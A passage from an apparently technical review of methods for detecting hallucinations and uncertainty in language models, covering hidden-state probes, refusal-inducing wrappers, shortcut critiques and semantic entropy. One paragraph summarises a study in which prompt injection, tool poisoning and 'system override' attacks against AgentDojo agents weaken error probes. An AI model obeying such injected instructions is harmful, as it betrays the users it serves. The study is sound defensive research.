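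The result is puzzling at first because the models' hidden states have different lengths. The first network in Gnosis only accepts states of the 1.7B model's length, so it can't process the 4B model's states directly. Ghasemabadi and Niu don't explain how they handled this, but they call the small wrapper a "reward model" for the larger ones, and a reward model scores finished text. So the 1.7B model most likely processed the question and the larger model's answer, and Gnosis read the hidden states this produced in the 1.7B model.

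If so, the experiment weakens the case for self-assessment. The detector used only the 1.7B model's reaction to the text, without access to the 4B model's hidden states, but still came within 0.03 of a detector with full access to them. Even that gap might not come from private information, since the 4B model may be better at reading maths than the 1.7B model.

Ghasemabadi and Niu interpret the transfer differently, as a sign that hallucinations have a common structure in models of different sizes. But they also found that transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style, such as two that reason at length before answering. A detector that depends on features of the text would also transfer best between such models.

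"Self-awareness" is also a loose description of Gnosis. The language model never receives the score, so its next token is the same whether or not Gnosis is running. If anything has an estimate of the model's reliability, it is the model and the wrapper together.

### Writing the reading back

The wrapper in *daimon*, a small open-source project from 2026, returns its reading to the model, which addresses the objection that the model never receives the score. The evidence for this wrapper is much thinner than for Gnosis, because it comes from the project's own documentation and mostly from small tests.

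The frozen model processes each prompt twice. On the first pass, the software copies the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the layers where linear probes found the clearest signs of uncertainty, usually the last third of the stack. A small network compresses the copies into "cognitive tokens", lists of numbers that the model's layers can attend to much as they attend to words.

On the second pass, an extra attention step at each chosen layer looks up the cognitive tokens and computes an addition, m. The layer's output then becomes, in simplified form:

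new hidden state = usual hidden state + gain × tanh(g) × m

Here g is the gate, a single number learned for each layer. Tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and a gate near zero leaves the layer almost unchanged. The user can change the gain after training. A gain of 1 keeps the injection at its training strength, 0 turns it off, and a negative value pushes the model towards confidence.

The developer has the frozen model answer questions and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then trains the wrapper to let the model answer the questions it got right and to make it refuse the ones it got wrong, with a response such as "I'm not confident enough to answer this question accurately." Training passes the error back through the frozen layers but adjusts only the wrapper.

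The first pass stops at the end of the prompt, so the wrapper takes its reading before the model writes an answer. It therefore resembles Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), which estimates whether the model will succeed. Gnosis, by contrast, can use the answer.

### Why injection can run away

The injection acts at every token the model writes, and over a long output its effect builds up until the model refuses everything. The documentation describes this as positive feedback. It probably happens because each new token draws on the stored states of earlier tokens, which the injection has already pushed towards doubt, and then receives its own push. To prevent this, the software can gradually reduce the injection towards a minimum strength, a method called automatic gain control, after a technique in electronics.

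In a 12-billion-parameter model, raising the gain from 0 to 1.5 smoothly increased the refusal rate from about 2% to about 51%. At some point between 1.5 and 2, the feedback became dominant. Changing the gain therefore lets an operator choose coverage without retraining. It doesn't make the refusals better targeted, and the documentation includes a warning that the setting is not "free calibration".

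Injection can also damage outputs other than refusals. The frozen model alone solved 7 of 15 programming tasks. With constant injection it solved 4, and when the developer restricted injection to the moment when the model decides what to do next, it solved 8. A read-only version, which used a probe's score to trigger an external lookup and injected nothing, also solved 8. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the methods, but they provide no evidence that injection achieves more than reading the score and acting on it.

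### What the refusals cost

For Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU-Pro, the documentation reports that the wrapper flagged 78% of the questions the model would have got wrong and raised selective accuracy from 0.585 to 0.622. The documentation doesn't give the number of right answers lost, but this can be calculated if both figures come from the same run.

Out of every 1,000 questions, the model alone gets 585 right and 415 wrong. Flagging 78% of the errors removes about 324 and leaves 91. For 62.2% of the remaining answers to be right, about 150 must be right, because 150 / (150 + 91) = 0.622. The other 435 right answers, or 74% of the original 585, are now refusals. Coverage is only about 24%.

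Without the wrapper, the model already declined 9.7% of the questions, but the calculation assumes it answered all of them. If the project counts the declined questions as errors, the share of right answers refused is 68%.

Either way, the wrapper refused right answers at almost as high a rate as wrong ones. With the 74% figure, its AUROC as a yes-or-no detector would be about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Under the points system described earlier, it would score higher than both answering everything and refusing everything only if the penalty for a wrong answer were between about 1.3 and 1.6 points.

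Other wrappers from the project did better. *meta-granite-8b*, the model card for a wrapper on IBM's Granite-3.3-8B, reports a test on 300 questions from MMLU. *meta-qwen-4b* reports one on 50 questions with Qwen3.5-4B. The table compares them with the MMLU-Pro run, using the estimates above for that run's coverage and share of right answers refused.

| Frozen model and test | Accuracy without wrapper | Selective accuracy | Coverage | Errors withheld | Right answers refused |
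|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 58.5% | 62.2% | 24% | 78% | 74% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, MMLU | 63% | 77% | 55% | 69% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | 72% | 100% | 24% | 100% | 67% |

The Granite result is the most convincing. The wrapper withheld 69% of the errors and 31% of the right answers, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 for a yes-or-no detector. The wrapper would score better than answering everything or refusing everything for any penalty between about 0.9 and 3.3 points. The 31% follows from the model card's counts and differs from the card's "over-refusal rate" of 43%, which is the share of refusals that were unnecessary.

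The same counts show that the injection can turn right answers into wrong ones, because it alters the computation that produces them. A read-only wrapper doesn't have this risk. Granite got 189 questions right without the wrapper and declined about 59 of those with it, which leaves 130. Only 126 of the answers it gave with the wrapper were right, so about four must have changed from right to wrong.

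In the Qwen3.5-4B test, the wrapper let through 12 answers, all correct. It withheld all 14 errors, but it refused 24 of the 36 questions the model could answer. The project also reports that selective accuracy rose from 53.2% to 72.0% for a Gemma model, but it doesn't report coverage, so the share of questions refused is unclear.

Earlier figures from the same line of work look far better but are inconsistent. *Meta-transformers* (2026) reports that 99.84% of one wrapper's refusals on MMLU were justified, that the wrappers with the best results refused about 63% of questions, and that the model without a wrapper answered about 83% correctly. If the model answers 83% of questions correctly, refusing is justified on at most 17%, so a wrapper that refuses 63% can be justified in at most 27% of its refusals. The figures may come from different sets of questions, but as published they can't support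 the claim of nearly perfect refusals.

### Whether a prompt could do the same

The project's main argument for a latent channel, one that works through hidden states, is a comparison with an ordinary instruction. The developer prompted Qwen2.5-14B that it could admit to being unsure. The model still declined only 7% of unanswerable questions, the same share as without the instruction, while the wrapper raised this to 87%. When no available tool suited a request, the model held back in 27% of cases by default, 33% with the instruction and 67% with the wrapper. The developer concludes that prompting can't reach the model's uncertainty signal.

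The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that training worked much better than this instruction. The wrapper had learned when to answer and when to decline from several hundred examples, and the comparison describes no such training for the instruction. A fairer test would compare the wrapper with a prompt containing worked examples, which had helped with P(True), or with a small set of extra weights trained on the same data.

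The wrapper is also large enough that it could learn to recognise kinds of question that call for a refusal, without any self-assessment. The version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 188 million trainable parameters, more than 35 times as many as Gnosis. One way to test for this kind of learning would be to inject the cognitive tokens from a different question. If the refusals stayed the same, the wrapper would be responding to the question through its own weights. If the refusals followed the swapped tokens, they would depend on the reading from the first pass, though that reading might also record only the type of question.

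### Training on one task or several

A wrapper trained on a single task tends to be cautious on other tasks too. *meta-qwen-14b-universal*, another of the project's model cards, compares wrappers on six kinds of decision an AI assistant has to make, with about 15 questions for each. The table shows the share of good decisions in four of them. One wrapper was trained on refusing MMLU questions, one on When2Call (a dataset about when to use a tool), and one on a mixture of tasks.

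| Decision | No wrapper | Trained on MMLU | Trained on When2Call | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline an unanswerable question | 0.13 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Hold back when no tool fits | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Answer from memory | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Use the right tool | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The wrapper trained on When2Call learned to decline unanswerable questions, although its training concerned tools. It also answered fewer questions whose answers the model knew, and the score for answering from memory fell from 0.93 to 0.73. Both changes would follow if the wrapper had mostly learned a general tendency to decline.

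The mixed training set contained 490 examples, 210 in which the right choice was to act and 280 in which it was to hold back. The wrapper trained on it kept most of the improvement on unanswerable questions and lost less elsewhere. Each category had only 15 questions, so a difference of 0.07 is a single question, and the wrapper's apparent lead in using tools means little. The drop from 0.93 to 0.73 is three questions. The training set also included examples of all six decisions, so the wrapper's good results show the benefit of broader training more than an ability to handle new kinds of question.

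None of these wrappers works with a different language model, and according to the model cards, even a fine-tuned version of the same model may need a new wrapper.

### Editing for answers, reading for refusals

Luo and colleagues combine reading and writing differently in a system called YOPO ("You Only Pass Once"). A trained network edits the hidden states to improve the model's answers. The system uses the fixed direction described earlier, not the editing network, to decide whether to decline.

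At three middle layers, the network takes the hidden state h at five positions in the prompt and replaces it with

h + a‖h‖u(h)

where u(h) is a direction of length 1 and a sets the size of the edit. The network computes both from h, so the edit depends on the input. On αNLI, a test of choosing the more plausible of two explanations, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 50.8% to 72.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter version the improvement was smaller, from 77.5% to 82.4%.

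Editing interferes with reading. On HellaSwag, a test on which Luo and colleagues had fitted nothing, the direction separated sufficient from insufficient contexts with an AUROC of 0.919 in the unedited 1.5B model. After the edit it fell to 0.836. One solution is to run the model twice, as the write-back wrapper above does, and take the reading from the unedited pass. YOPO avoids the second pass with another small network, M, which learns to recover the unedited state from the edited one. Training minimises the average of

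‖M(edited state) − unedited state‖²

and needs no labels, only the two states for each input. The recovered states gave an AUROC of 0.888, which is 63% of the way back. On the 7B model the edit had cost just 0.016, and M restored nearly all of it.

On αNLI, where one context in four was insufficient, the complete system with the 1.5B model handled 75.3% of items correctly, meaning it answered correctly when the context sufficed and refused when it didn't. The frozen model alone scored 37.5%. Two separate passes also scored 75.3% but took twice the computation.

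Part of this success may come from how Luo and colleagues built the test. They made contexts insufficient by replacing the original text with unrelated text, and the direction already separated sufficient from insufficient contexts at layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.905. They consider that layer too early for the model to have judged sufficiency, so the direction was probably detecting signs of the replacement.

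Four datasets with human labels give better evidence. Luo and colleagues tested three editing methods at three model sizes on each dataset, for a total of 36 combinations. They trained the editors only on answerable questions, and the edited models largely stopped declining to answer on their own. Adding the direction raised the share of right responses by 23 to 48 percentage points over the edited model alone. The whole system did better than the unedited model in 31 of the 36 combinations. The five exceptions were all on the hardest dataset, where much of the unedited model's score came from declining.

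These results favour keeping the decision to refuse separate from the part that changes the answer. So does the earlier comparison on new datasets, where an editing network trained to judge sufficiency was 3.4 points below simply asking the model, and the fixed direction was 8.9 points above. However, both comparisons concern whether a passage contains the answer. A model can still misread a passage that does, and YOPO has no score for that kind of error.

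## The case that detectors learn their training questions

A detector can score well without measuring whether a particular answer is right. If a model makes most of its errors on history questions, a classifier that recognises history questions will separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, as long as the questions stay similar. Sceptics think much of the published success comes from such cues, which may lie in the topic, the phrasing or how the dataset was built. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, argue that current detectors rely on such cues and do no better than chance on data unlike their training set.

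### A rule that checks only the task

Their main example is RAGTruth, a dataset of model-written texts in which people marked the statements that the source material didn't support. The three tasks were answering everyday questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, the annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

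Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It reached an AUROC of 0.712 without using the content of the texts. On the same test, SAPLMA scored 0.704, and ReDeEP, one of the best published methods, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. ReDeEP combines measures of how much the model attends to the source material and how much its feed-forward layers change the prediction.

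The version of ReDeEP that scored 0.733 overall scored only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions when each task was measured separately. Most of its overall score therefore came from differences between the tasks. The business-description prompts were easy to distinguish because their data was in JSON, and a linear probe on the hidden states identified them perfectly.

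Pooling the tasks doesn't always distort the result this much. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a probe that scored 0.894 on RAGTruth with the tasks pooled and 0.859 when each task was scored separately and the scores were averaged.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on RAGTruth work on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and vice versa. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B. The SAE classifier uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents hidden states using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

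| Detector | RAGTruth, trained on RAGTruth | SQuAD, trained on SQuAD | SQuAD, trained on RAGTruth | RAGTruth, trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear probe) | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 | 0.448 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| SAE classifier | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 | 0.500 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | – | 0.552 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 | – |

The elaborate methods had no clear advantage over the linear probe, which scored highest on both datasets when training and test data matched. The ranking changed on other language models, and no method was consistently best. Every method fell to roughly chance when tested on the dataset it was not trained on.

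A lower score on new data doesn't always mean that a detector has failed, because the new data may simply contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, which simple inputs can reach, and a ceiling, the best score possible from all the input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on unfamiliar data. A probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest score it could have reached also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of what was available on the familiar data and 82% on the unfamiliar data, so the networks' internal states were as informative as before.

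That explanation doesn't work for SQuAD, because a linear probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.686. The hidden states therefore contained usable information about these errors, which the probe trained on RAGTruth did not detect. A better defense of the RAGTruth detectors is that they were weak from the start. The linear probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks, so it had little accuracy to transfer. Dubanowska and colleagues also acknowledge that a narrower definition of hallucination might transfer better.

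### When the prompt contains the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt included both a correct answer and a false one, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control, TxtEmb, measures how much the wording of the false answer overlaps with that of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight, and uses no internal states. It needs the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have, but in these four datasets the model had seen that answer too. TxtEmb scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's result as an artefact if it is within 0.05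 of the TxtEmb score.

They also built their own detector, DRIFT. It averages the hidden states over the answer at four of the model's upper layers, takes the differences between layers and feeds them to a linear classifier. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

DRIFT and SAPLMA, which both train on labelled answers, still scored well on HaluBench, where the prompt doesn't include the answer. Both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. Methods that use no correctness labels mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The paper gives the HaluBench score of TxtEmb, the text control, as 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another, so it is unclear how far the two detectors beat it.

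On RAGTruth, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored just below 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that RAGTruth remains unsolved. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39. They used only 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT takes about 49,000 inputs per answer. The probe in *Grounding Probes* did far better there with the full training set, so the shortage of examples may explain much of the low scores.

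### Predicting errors from the question alone

A dataset can contain shortcuts even when the prompt includes no answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three:

- A model may be better at some subjects than others, so the subject predicts the result.
- Guessing often succeeds on a question with two options and almost never on an open one.
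- The answer key may be incomplete. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it marks "mathematics" wrong, and the detector learns that questions of this type tend to fail.

To measure the combined effect, Seo and colleagues use sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers. They train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder has no access to Llama and is too small to store much knowledge of its own, so any success must come from the question. Across six datasets, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83.

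Seo and colleagues then subtract this score from the score of a probe on Llama's hidden states and treat the difference as the contribution of Llama's own knowledge. They repeat the test after removing the two-option questions, or after splitting the data so that the subjects of the test questions don't appear in training.

| Dataset | Question-only encoder | Probe on hidden states | Difference |
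|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The best-looking result, 0.888 on ParaRel, depends most on the questions. Without the shortcuts, the probe's scores fall by 0.07 to 0.19 but stay above the encoder's. This supports a moderate sceptical view, that shortcuts inflate the scores but don't fully explain them. How much they leave unexplained is uncertain, because AUROC scores from two sources don't simply add up and hidden states may contain cues about the question that a small encoder misses.

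A much simpler signal was less sensitive to the change of subject. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On the original version of ParaRel, this signal scored 0.692. With new subjects it scored 0.731, slightly above the probe's 0.703.

They also object to SelfAware, a popular test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model. Recognising such questions as unanswerable requires reading comprehension but no information about what the model knows.

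### More flexible probes and unfamiliar tasks

One possible remedy is a detector that adapts better to its task. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few trainable vectors among the token embeddings at the model's input and train them together with a linear probe. The model's weights stay frozen, but the inserted vectors change its hidden states in ways that make errors easier to detect. PEP did better than an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868.

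The improvement mostly disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. PEP scored 0.625 to the linear probe's 0.549 on TriviaQA, 0.527 to 0.512 on medical exam questions, and 0.516 to 0.568 on maths word problems. This is a hard test because the datasets differ in the form of the answer and the kind of mistake, but a public chatbot receives all three kinds of question.

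### Cues that reverse

Sometimes a detector does worse than chance on new data because the cue it learned now predicts the opposite label. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements. Probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on similar statements, but on negated versions, those at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. They had probably learned whether the subject and the description belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms.

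Hostile instructions may have a similar effect. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in banking, travel and office work. They trained linear probes on ordinary runs to predict whether the next tool call would be wrong. They then tested the probes on new tasks, both without an attack and under three kinds of attack.

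In ordinary runs, the probes' AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.70 for the three models. Two of the attacks, prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and tool poisoning, hardly changed it. The third, system override, lowered it for every model, including from 0.695 to 0.431 for Qwen2.5-14B. The average entropy of the tool call's tokens, which needs no training, had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.82 in all conditions.

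After correction for multiple comparisons, only the differences for Qwen2.5-14B under system override were significant. The comparison also favours entropy, which uses the tool call, while the probe uses one hidden state from just before the call. The probes had only 1,027 training records, shared among three models. The experiment shows that an attack can make a probe useless while a simpler signal still works, but it doesn't show why, or whether a better probe would also fail.

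### Detectors that carry over

Other detectors have passed tests on new data. BEATRICE, for instance, scored at least 0.81 on three question sets that Liu and colleagues had kept out of its training. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a small neural network on the hidden states at that word. The network had to judge whether the word was appropriate:

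| | "True" added | "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

Each combination appears equally often. If short answers are usually right, an ordinary probe can use length as a cue. Length alone doesn't predict these labels, because half of the short answers are labeled 1 and half are labeled 0.

The table compares this method with an ordinary right-or-wrong probe. Both were trained only on TriviaQA. The models wrote their own answers without seeing a reference, which avoids the problem that Hussain and Kantarcioglu found in HaluEval.

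| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| | True/False | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| | True/False | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| | True/False | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

The new method did better in five of the six tests on unseen datasets but worse on TriviaQA itself for Gemma and Llama, as expected if the ordinary probes had relied on cues specific to TriviaQA. However, the two probes also use hidden states at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge.

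They also claim that the labels remove answer-only shortcuts "by construction", which goes too far. A neural network can still use a cue such as answer length by combining it with the word that follows the answer, predicting 1 for a short answer followed by "True" and for a long answer followed by "False". The design makes shortcuts harder to use, and the evidence that it helps is the improvement on new datasets.

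Transfer also depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the more common label. For Llama, the margin was 18.9 percentage points when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset and 15.2 on other datasets. For Gemma and Qwen, the average margin on other datasets was negative. The model can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma had the highest HaluEval score in the table above.

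Training probes on several datasets at once also helps. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on a single dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The models read supplied answers in these tests, so the scores may not hold for answers they write themselves.

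*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well among five types of true and false statements, but probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, failed on those types. A probe trained on every type worked on all of them. A single probe can therefore cover many kinds of falsehood, but the result doesn't show that it would work on a kind left out of its training.

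### Internal Confidence

Another reply to the sceptics is a method that has no labelled training questions to memorise. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, call theirs Internal Confidence. It estimates whether a model can answer a question before the model writes anything:

1. The software adds an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the model can answer the question accurately.
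2. The software applies the model's final step, which turns hidden states into next-token probabilities, at every layer for the last few tokens, comparing only "Yes" with "No". This gives a separate P(Yes) for each layer and token.
3. It takes a weighted average of these values, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last token.

The weight of a layer or token at distance d from the last one is proportional to exp(−d²). The last layer gets 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and all the others together about 1%. The same proportions apply to tokens, so the last two layers at the last two tokens supply about 97% of the final score.

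The table gives AUROC on trivia questions, science questions (SciQ) and maths word problems (GSM8K). The last column uses only P(Yes) from the last layer and last token.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Average | Average, last P(Yes) only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.555 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.609 |

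These scores are modest, but the method is fast. For Qwen on GSM8K, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that need an answer took 10 seconds to three minutes. One of those methods, based on the probability of the whole answer, had a slightly higher AUROC (0.685 against 0.668).

Internal Confidence, which needs no training, compares better with trained detectors when the questions are unlike those the detectors were trained on. It scored 0.719 on TriviaQA, where Mrykhin and Malykh obtained 0.549 and 0.625 after training on other tasks, though the language models differ. An untrained method may therefore work better on unfamiliar questions than a detector trained on other tasks.

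Cues in the question can still affect the method. The frozen model may have learned from its own training to answer "No" on certain topics whether or not it has the relevant fact. The scores are also poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three models. Correcting them would take labelled questions, and the correction might then fail on questions of a different kind.

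### What separates success from failure

The clearest difference is how much the task changes. BEATRICE and the True/False probes moved from one set of short factual questions to another, and in both sets most errors were failures of memory. Mrykhin and Malykh tested whether detectors transferred between trivia, medicine and arithmetic, where the errors have different causes. A similar format isn't enough for transfer, though. A linear probe trained on the question-answering part of RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD, even though both involve answering questions from a passage.

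Who wrote the training answers also matters. BEATRICE and the True/False probes were trained on answers the model wrote itself. DRIFT lost most of its advantage when the model had to write its own answers, and Lee and colleagues limit their claims about a single dominant direction to tests with prepared pairs of replies.

More training data probably helps, but only on the type of task it covers. BEATRICE had 30,000 training questions and the True/False probes had 20,000, while RAGTruth has fewer than 3,000 prompts. Mrykhin and Malykh used more than 14,000 training questions in every combination, but their detectors still failed on the task left out of training.

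None of these studies changes one factor at a time, so the factors' relative importance is uncertain. Some labelled examples from the new setting can recover part of the lost performance. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a detector that selects informative parts of a model's feed-forward layers. Selecting them with just 30 labelled examples from the new dataset generally gave better accuracy than selecting them with another dataset's full training set.

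## The case that the signal tracks recall and consistency, not truth

Some detectors keep working on questions unlike those in their training data, so they must measure something more general than the quirks of one dataset. A third group of researchers accepts that the signal is real and comes from the model, but doubts that it tracks truth. They think it reflects how readily and consistently the model produces an answer. Answers produced readily and consistently are usually right, which would explain why detectors do well on average. But a model can produce a popular misconception in the same way, and the detector would then score it as knowledge.

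If this view is right, a system that refuses based on such a signal will decline when the model is guessing but will still give wrong answers that the model produces consistently.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, without using hidden states. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) observe that a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations". For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D.

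Comparing the wording of the answers would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ only in form. The method therefore compares meanings:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software estimates the probability of each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

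semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. The simplest version estimates it as the share of sampled answers with that meaning. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a linear probe on the final hidden state. The probe had only 400 training questions per dataset, which is few for a classifier with thousands of inputs. BEATRICE, which had 30,000 training questions, roughly matched sampling on unfamiliar questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence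 of how well hidden states can predict errors at best, but it shows that consistency alone predicts many errors without labelled examples.

The entropy formula doesn't take into account whether answers are correct, so ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just as ten identical right ones do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude consistent errors learned from false training data, which they consider a separate problem with a different cause.

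### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Sampling ten extra answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single hidden state. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state for the model's most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low at the threshold that made each group as uniform as possible, and trained the probe to tell the two groups apart. This training requires no labels showing which answers are right.

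The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Since the weights stayed frozen, an ordinary model's hidden states must contain information about how much its answers would vary.

Kossen and colleagues also checked whether the probes track changes in the model's uncertainty about the same questions. They gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it was trained without passages. However, some of the best scores were on the biomedical set BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe can do well by recognising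 the type of question.

On familiar tasks, these probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on whether answers were correct. On new tasks, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the variability of a model's answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world, so a probe trained on correctness is more likely to pick up features specific to one dataset. If they are right, consistency is the part of the signal that carries over to new tasks.

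Semantic entropy probes did much worse in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, scoring near chance on every dataset. Four of those datasets included the correct answer in the prompt, so they don't test recall as Kossen and colleagues' experiments did. One of the four is TruthfulQA, where consistency should be a poor guide to truth because the questions invite misconceptions. DRIFT scored 0.729 on it, but the text-overlap control came within 0.05 of that, so the result is weak evidence that hidden states reveal misconceptions.

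### Wrong answers that never vary

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) gives a medical example of a consistent error. A model that interprets images was given an image of the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine, and answered "Colon" every time. A consistency check passed the answers because they all agreed.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well different detectors separate self-consistent errors from correct answers, and did the same for errors whose meaning varied across samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

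| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Every method did worse on the errors that never vary, but the probes stayed well above chance. This counts against the strongest version of the third view, that hidden states reflect only firmness. A probe could beat chance on this test by learning that very consistent answers are more often wrong, because the right answers in the comparison sometimes vary. But reversing semantic entropy in this way would give an AUROC of at most 0.64, so the probes must have used something else too.

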